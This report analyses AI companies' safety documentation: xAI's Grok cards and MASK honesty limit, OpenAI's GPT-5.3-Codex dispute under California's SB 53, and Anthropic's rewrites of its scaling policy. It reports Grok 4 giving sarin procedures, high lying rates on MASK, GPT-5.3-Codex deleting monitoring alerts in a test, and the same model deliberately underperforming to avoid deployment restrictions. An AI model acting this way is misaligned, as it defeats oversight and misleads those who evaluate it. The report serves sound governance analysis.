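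After xAI published the card, Grok 4 complied with a plain request from Stein-Perlman for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It stopped complying within about a week. One person's trial of one question can't establish a failure rate, and Stein-Perlman did not say whether the procedures would have worked, but the filters should have caught exactly this kind of question. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August, so the version xAI tested may not have reached every user when the card came out. The company did not reply to Stein-Perlman's post.

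The card also covers only the products "now available to our customers", meaning those available in August. Its argument rests on safeguards, so it supports the 9 July release only if the same safeguards were already working then. Stein-Perlman found no meaningful safeguards at launch.

xAI also changed what it reported about outside testing. The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. It included the institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. By 22 August xAI had removed the name and that finding, without announcing the change or altering the card's date. It kept the reassuring conclusion about cyberattacks. The institute may have objected to the wording or to being named, but xAI gave no reason.

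### The honesty limit

xAI set one numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. It would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was "less than 1 out of 2".

MASK contains 1,000 questions that give a model a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model the same thing without the role or the pressure, to find out what it believes. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie. Grok 4 lied on 43 per cent of the questions, which was low enough to pass.

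The limit is more lenient than it sounds, because evasive answers, refusals and cases where the model has no settled belief count as not lying. A model that lied on 49 questions out of 100 and dodged the other 51 would pass without giving a single honest answer. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63 per cent of the time and was honest 14 per cent of the time.

Passing MASK is very weak evidence that people could keep control of Grok 4, and it would still be weak if the limit were 5 per cent. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie for whoever is instructing it, but the danger of losing control comes from a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model would have good reason to appear honest during a test. xAI acknowledged in the same framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a question about mammoths at a zoo is easy to recognise as one. A model could also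 be honest about its beliefs and still act against its operators' wishes. xAI did have a reasonable case for measuring honesty, since a model that deceives its operators is harder to correct and there were few established tests to choose from.

The limit did not delay a release either. About a week after setting it, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose dishonesty rate was 71.9 per cent. An addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives the company's reasons. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Stein-Perlman considered this a violation because the limit had no exception for programming models. However, xAI had said later in the framework that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. This makes a breach harder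 to establish and means the limit was never firm.

### A missing pass mark at OpenAI

xAI was not the only company whose results were hard to connect to its conclusions. In June 2025 Stein-Perlman had argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published scores without explaining why those scores showed that a model was safe.

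OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability. The models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden string of text, and they could not complete realistic network exercises unless testers supplied the attack code. But Deep Research, OpenAI's report-writing tool, solved 70 per cent of the professional puzzles without using the internet. OpenAI never said what share would be sufficient, so outsiders could not check whether this score fell short. The conclusion may well have been right, but only the network exercises support it.

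A pass mark also means little unless the developer fixes the scoring method. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised the same model's score from 5 per cent to 100 per cent by eliciting its abilities better.

None of the companies replied officially in the comments on the post. One commenter defended very high pass marks, arguing that short tests leave out the long memory and continual learning that real work demands. That might justify a pass mark of 90 per cent, but it doesn't justify keeping the mark secret. When another commenter asked why any of this mattered, Stein-Perlman answered that good tests were better than nothing, but that in practice the results probably had little effect on companies' safeguards or decisions to deploy.

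By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, as Stein-Perlman observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Their safety claims in biology therefore depended less on low test scores and more on filters and security, about which xAI had published the least.

### Whether later Grok cards are easier to check

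xAI's reporting improved in several ways. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it began to report how often forbidden requests slipped past its input filters. It also reported that the underlying model answered up to 7 per cent of harmful requests, a less flattering figure than Grok 4's zero.

The company joined SpaceX in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, the day SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release. The card states that the company tested the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted. It gives separate results for several kinds of jailbreak, including an unfavourable result on the public StrongReject test, where Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help 3.9 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.5.

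The honesty result is hard to compare with earlier ones. Grok 4.6 had a dishonesty rate of 1.9 per cent on "MASK-Rectified", a version of MASK that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, since role-play is not lying, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 43 per cent came from greater honesty. Training may also have lowered the score. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI explained that it penalised harmful tendencies in training, partly by using situations designed to provoke them. If some of those situations resembled MASK, a low score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Five days after the release, SpaceXAI corrected the MASK result without giving the old figure in its change log.

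In the framework it wrote in December 2025 to comply with a new California law, xAI (2025) kept both the MASK limit and the limit of 1 in 20 forbidden questions. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both and gave no numerical threshold for anything. It now promises to evaluate a model before public release and to proceed only if it judges, from the evidence as a whole, that the risks are "acceptable". The promise to evaluate before release is stronger than anything in the 2025 version, but outsiders have no figure to check the judgment against.

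This makes one statement in the Grok 4.6 card impossible to verify. SpaceXAI wrote that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge" (FAIF is its name for the framework). Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, three times the experts' average, but neither the December framework nor the June one contains a threshold for that test. The only threshold xAI had ever proposed for it was 15 per cent, given as an example in the draft, and it was unclear whether that applied to a model with or without safeguards.

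Other claims have the same weakness. SpaceXAI said outside evaluators "corroborated" its cyber results for Grok 4.6, but it did not name them or publish their findings. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company claimed a record for the next model, released in September, on HackerBench. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's internal test of whether models block malicious hacking requests.

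### What xAI was free to do

xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so it had not promised a system card for each major model. It had promised thresholds at Seoul, but its draft left the numbers blank. The final version was about two months late by xAI's own timetable when Grok 4 came out.

xAI had no thresholds in July, so none of its own rules could delay Grok 4. In August it published the 50 per cent limit and the 43 per cent score on the same day, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit after seeing the score. xAI released its next model even though that model exceeded the limit. It probably gained little from later changing the grading and dropping the limit, since it had already shown that exceeding the limit would not stop a release.

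Inexperience and a lack of staff explain much of this. xAI had only a few people working on safety, according to Stein-Perlman, and Grok 4's card was its first. A company determined to hide bad results would not have published a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent a week after setting a limit of 50 per cent. Staff shortages explain less well why xAI removed the British institute's name and its warning about weapons but kept the favourable cyber result. They also don't explain why SpaceXAI, with a much longer card and a year's more experience, reported that Grok 4.6 was below thresholds it had not published, since publishing them, if they exist, would take only a line.

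## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute under California's binding law

In 2025, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own honesty limit, and no authority could penalise xAI for it. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from the largest developers if they break their own safety frameworks. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model launched on 5 February.

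### What SB 53 requires

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, no other state had passed a statute specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. The act (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

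| Duty of a large developer | Terms |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review it every year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Before deployment or at the same time |
| Send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
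| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law also bars retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report a violation.

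The reporting duty would have changed some of the earlier cases. A system card can serve as the required report, but it must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the models were above the computing threshold, Google could not legally have waited 22 days after launch to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nor could xAI have waited 42 days for Grok 4. Calling a model "experimental" would be a weaker excuse, because making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to stretch that exemption to cover a public trial. Disputes like the one over OpenAI's Pro versions could continue, because each company describes in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a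 new report.

SB 53 does not require a company to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model. The company's framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. It can also weaken them later if it publishes the change and a justification. Read literally, the 30-day rule would let a company release a model under a changed framework and publish the change weeks later.

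### The misalignment clause

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company lacked definitive evidence of a High capability but could not rule one out, so it was treating the model as High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

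OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if it deployed a model with this rating on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. If it were also skilled at hacking and the company's staff used it widely, it might disable the systems that monitor it, sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. OpenAI has separate safeguards against misuse by customers, which it did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

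OpenAI had been monitoring what its models did inside the company for five months, but it reviewed their actions only afterward, so it could detect a harmful action but not prevent it. OpenAI wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company explains why its protections are sufficient. It thought the monitoring did suggest that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

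OpenAI therefore needed the clause not to apply. In a note in the card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to make this explicit in future versions. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary.

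### The accusation and the defence

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the High rating triggered the clause, regardless of the model's autonomy. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the wording really was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 only required a company to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it as needed.

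Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected the claim of ambiguity. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related skills. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment, according to the spokesperson.

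The group's review is evidence that OpenAI followed its procedure, but it is not an independent check. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject their recommendations and can make decisions without them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended ending the leadership's power to override the group. It also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

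### How the framework reads

OpenAI's framework had contained the words "in conjunction with" since April 2025, before the launch, but in a different column from the safeguards.

| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| List of safeguards for High cyber models | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | A model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
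| Entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category | Either |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Treats a lack of autonomy as a claim to establish with evaluations | The critics' |

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The framework describes the safeguards as specific to each risk, and it tells staff to begin by identifying plausible ways harm could occur. If this kind of harm requires a model to act autonomously for long periods, a model that can't do so would not need the safeguards against it.

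The list of safeguards is harder to reconcile with that reading. In that list, OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. It could also have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" there.

The entry on autonomy could mean that every High model needs a misalignment report, including the models OpenAI had rated High in biology since 2025. It could also mean that only High models with long-range autonomy need one. A neighbouring entry, on models that undermine safeguards, supports the second reading because it calls for OpenAI to respond to "the discovered capability and/or propensity".

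The appendix provides the best argument against OpenAI. It lists five claims that could show a model is safe enough from misalignment, such as that it reliably follows instructions or that people and other AI systems oversee its actions effectively. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is an evaluation of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy meant the clause did not apply, there would be little reason to list it as a way to satisfy the clause. The appendix is only illustrative, but it suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a Safeguards Report and supported it with tests.

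That would also have made any breach less serious than it first appears. OpenAI would have had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously in the way the framework was meant to guard against, but it would not necessarily have had to build new controls.

### How autonomous was the model?

Some of the evidence in OpenAI's own card pointed towards greater autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI's testers had not intended this to be possible. After they fixed the fault, the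 model kept trying similar methods without success.

In this simulation, the model had instructions to attack, so the result does not show that it would attack OpenAI's systems unprompted. But evading monitoring was one of the dangers the clause addressed.

The best outside evidence for OpenAI's side came from the security firm Irregular. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often made a plausible start, then lost track of its reasoning between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. These weaknesses would seriously hinder a model running a long operation alone.

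Apollo Research found that the model rarely acted deceptively, but it scored 0.88 out of 1 when instructed to sabotage another model, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, in some cases reasoning that this would help it avoid deployment restrictions. A low score might therefore understate what it could do.

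Together, these results make it plausible that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet the framework's demanding definition of long-range autonomy, but they do not rule out that it did.

### Who has to prove a lack of autonomy?

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. As with its hacking puzzles, it published no pass mark. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the model scored 77.3 per cent on TerminalBench, up from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

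When a company cannot measure whether a model meets the trigger for safeguards, whether it needs them depends on what it has to prove. Suppose its experts initially put the chance that a model is dangerously autonomous at 30 per cent, and their proxy test detects 60 per cent of such models with no false positives. If the test is negative, the chance falls to about 15 per cent (0.12 divided by 0.82). The company could then proceed without safeguards if they are required only when autonomy is more likely than not, but not if it has to rule out autonomy with 95 per cent confidence.

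OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It was less strict about autonomy, where it took the lack of a demonstrated capability as sufficient reason not to assume one. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have been consistent and assumed the model was autonomous until it could show otherwise.

There are reasonable objections to that rule. No test can prove that a model will never act autonomously for long periods, so if anything short of certainty triggered the safeguards, OpenAI's condition would have no effect. The framework also allows a holistic judgment of the evidence. A company might respond to the rule by promising safeguards only for abilities it can already measure, which would leave out some of the dangers that are hardest to test for. Although Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had broken the law, he acknowledged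 that SB 53 was punishing it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

The burden should still fall mainly on the developer, because it wrote the trigger and controls access to the model. Otherwise it could avoid a safeguard by failing to develop the test. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to invest in evaluations for long-range autonomy, but ten months later it still had no robust one. A regulator could accept proxy tests, but it would need to know the pass mark in advance and how well the tests predict the ability. If it remained unclear whether the model had that ability, the developer could limit internal use until it had better evidence.

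### The attorney general and the new framework

A representative of the California attorney general told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department accepted OpenAI's reading, was still examining it or never took up the complaint. Nolan's follow-up article in July mentioned no enforcement action.

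A court would have to decide whether the clause was a binding commitment and what it meant. OpenAI's good faith might not fully protect it, because the exception in SB 53 covers statements made reasonably and in good faith, such as the company's assurance that it had complied, but not a failure to follow the framework. Good faith might still make that violation less severe.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets legal requirements and is now its official framework under SB 53. It keeps the old High definition for cybersecurity almost word for word, as the second of three tiers, but omits the clause requiring safeguards against misalignment. It also has tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory". The company still promises to tailor its safeguards to each model and to withhold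 a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI describes it as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the clause critics had tried to enforce no longer appears in the document OpenAI designates for compliance. SB 53 would still prohibit materially misleading statements about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, so the company could not safely claim to follow the older Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

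Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy before OpenAI did. It announced before SB 53 took effect that it would use a new document for compliance and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company has a reason to do this once it can be fined for breaking a promise. It can keep publishing ambitious plans without making each of them enforceable, but the public gets a weaker legal guarantee.

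In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that, with the legislative session nearly over, the changes might not pass in time. By then Johnston had renewed the complaint, telling Nolan (2026) that the newer models behind July's hack of the AI company Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*).

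### Did OpenAI break the rule, and what did it gain?

On the most natural reading of the framework, OpenAI needed either misalignment safeguards or a documented case that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI appears to have had neither in the required form, so it probably broke its framework if it was using the model internally on a large scale. The contrary reading is weaker but not absurd, and no court has ruled on it.

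The clause covered OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would not have stopped the company from selling the model, but following it might have slowed internal use. OpenAI's programmers had relied on early versions to find faults in the model's training and manage its deployment, and Altman credited the model with helping the company ship it much faster. OpenAI avoided having to restrict such work, build controls that could stop a harmful action in progress, or write a report on autonomy that its existing tests might not have supported. The possible fine was too small to outweigh these advantages, and Mowshowitz would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid it.

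A drafting mistake is a believable explanation. The disputed phrase was already in the framework, and OpenAI itself pointed out both the problem and the weakness of its monitoring. OpenAI also had little reason to breach the clause deliberately, because SB 53 allowed it to amend the clause and publish its reasons within 30 days. But it had time to notice the mistake. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity, and before the launch The Decoder reproduced the clause in a report that the next Codex update would reach that level. OpenAI announced the narrower meaning only when the clause first applied to one of its models. Records from April 2025 showing what the drafters intended would be better evidence than a note written for the launch.

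## Anthropic's move from fixed thresholds to risk reports in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without a robust test of its autonomy, and Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but the judgment was more subjective than it wanted. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, though it still delayed a training run in November.

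### A rule-out that became harder to support

A model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security, which it had used for its most capable models since May 2025. It would also have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

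On 10 February Anthropic said it had found that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had made the same point in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A junior researcher's job is hard to turn into a test score, because a model can do well on set tasks and still not notice that an experiment is pointless. The people best placed to judge are employees who work with the model every day, and their employer wants to release it.

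The admission mattered because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic still ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it also wrote much of the documentation that crossing it would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 10 February it published the external version of the report for Opus 4.6. OpenAI, by contrast, treated GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of demonstrated autonomy as a reason not to write a comparable report.

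A sabotage report is close to a safety case because the developer has to argue in it that a particular danger is under control. In its later policy, Anthropic said such an argument would probably use evidence that the model cannot do irreversible damage unnoticed, has no tendency to deceive or sabotage, would be caught by monitoring, or lacks access to anything important.

These layers support one another less than they seem to. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model would attempt sabotage and a 10 per cent chance that an attempt would escape notice. If the two were independent, the chance of undetected sabotage would be 0.5 per cent. But a model that could hide its aims from testers might also be good at evading monitors, so the chance could be much closer to 5 per cent.

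### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It was a complete rewrite, but Anthropic had been loosening fixed rules since 2024. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. Others had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new 2024 policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

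| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless a rival's conduct justified lower safeguards | No general commitment to pause |
| Next threshold for AI research | Automates an entry-level researcher's work | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic must do at that threshold | Write an affirmative case and have ASL-3 security | Pursue its published safety goals and report on them, with outside review |
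| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place but had weakened its promises about future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

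Anthropic set out those conditions in an appendix. A "highly capable" model is one that meets the new AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

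The first two conditions are unlikely to hold often. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a secure lead. A single reckless competitor makes the second condition fail. The appendix therefore does not require Anthropic to delay in an ordinary close race.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must describe the threats, test results and safeguards, then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which system cards rarely do. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

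A risk report does not control whether Anthropic releases a model, and Anthropic does not have to publish one for each launch. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that comes within scope. Anthropic could also conclude in a report that the risk is high but that it should proceed, because stopping would leave AI development to less careful companies. If that comparison with other companies plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

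Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, get an almost complete copy of the report and can publish criticism of Anthropic. But they get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company can act before they finish. In February Anthropic said none of its current models required such a review, though it was already running pilots.

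Although its own reviews were narrow in scope, Anthropic recommended something close to binding approval for the industry. It wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because it could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Government action had also been slower than it had hoped.

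It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

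Another reason for the change, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, similarly thought that crisp thresholds with automatic consequences distorted incentives and judgment. A regulator with fixed thresholds would create the same incentive, and the developer would usually know more about the model than the regulator did.

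Having an incentive does not prove that Anthropic acted on it. In May 2025 the company did the opposite, applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 before establishing that they were necessary. Its handling of Opus 4.6 fits the concern better, because it still concluded that the model was below a capability threshold, though it found this hard to support. But it publicly admitted that the conclusion was becoming harder to support, and it published the sabotage report it had promised.

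### Whether the old promise was binding

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that withdrawing the promises openly was better than breaking them quietly just before a release. The complaint was that people had relied on them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be accountable for having made the promise.

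Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed amendments and, from its second version, included the exception for competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Thomas, who conceded more, thought that much of the first version's text and many employees' statements about it had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism.

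Thomas also said that staff had discussed something like the new policy since January 2025, and that many had been able to see drafts similar to the final one for at least three months. The rewrite was therefore not a quick response to Opus 4.6. But this means Anthropic was considering a less binding policy while it still presented the old one to the public as its rule.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they saw little value in a commitment it would not follow. A company that kept the commitment to pause but relied on the exception would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would weaken their policies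 without adding comparable reports.

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but was concerned that, without fixed thresholds that stop development, danger could rise gradually without ever triggering an alarm. The old threshold had a similar weakness in practice, because Anthropic could see that Opus 4.6 was approaching it but could not say with confidence whether the model had reached it.

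### Four amendments by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months.

| Version | Main changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Rewords the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Mixed |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes updates between risk reports | Unclear from the change log |
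| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; limits who must receive unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

The most important changes concerned the AI research threshold. Under the April version, a model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if AI progress became twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend could lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold increase.

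Anthropic said on its website that the April amendments did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. One effect was to rule out a reading under which doubling researchers' productivity would have met the threshold. The threshold would have been easier to meet under that reading, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

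The July amendment narrowed the threshold further. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain each year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. One could argue that this met the threshold as worded in April, but it does not meet the July version because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may just continue. This distinction is reasonable, but AI would already be responsible for half the progress, and the pace could jump if whatever was slowing the other half went away.

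Version 3.0 made later launches easier in one respect. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to either rule out AI R&D-4 again for the next significantly stronger model or write an affirmative case. After 24 February it had to do neither, although the risk reports address some of the same questions. Of the later amendments, July's is the most likely to have made a launch easier, because a model could meet the April threshold but not the July one. Anthropic would have to publish its assessment of the same model under both wordings to establish whether this happened.

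### The delay of November 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing for more caution than the policy required. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

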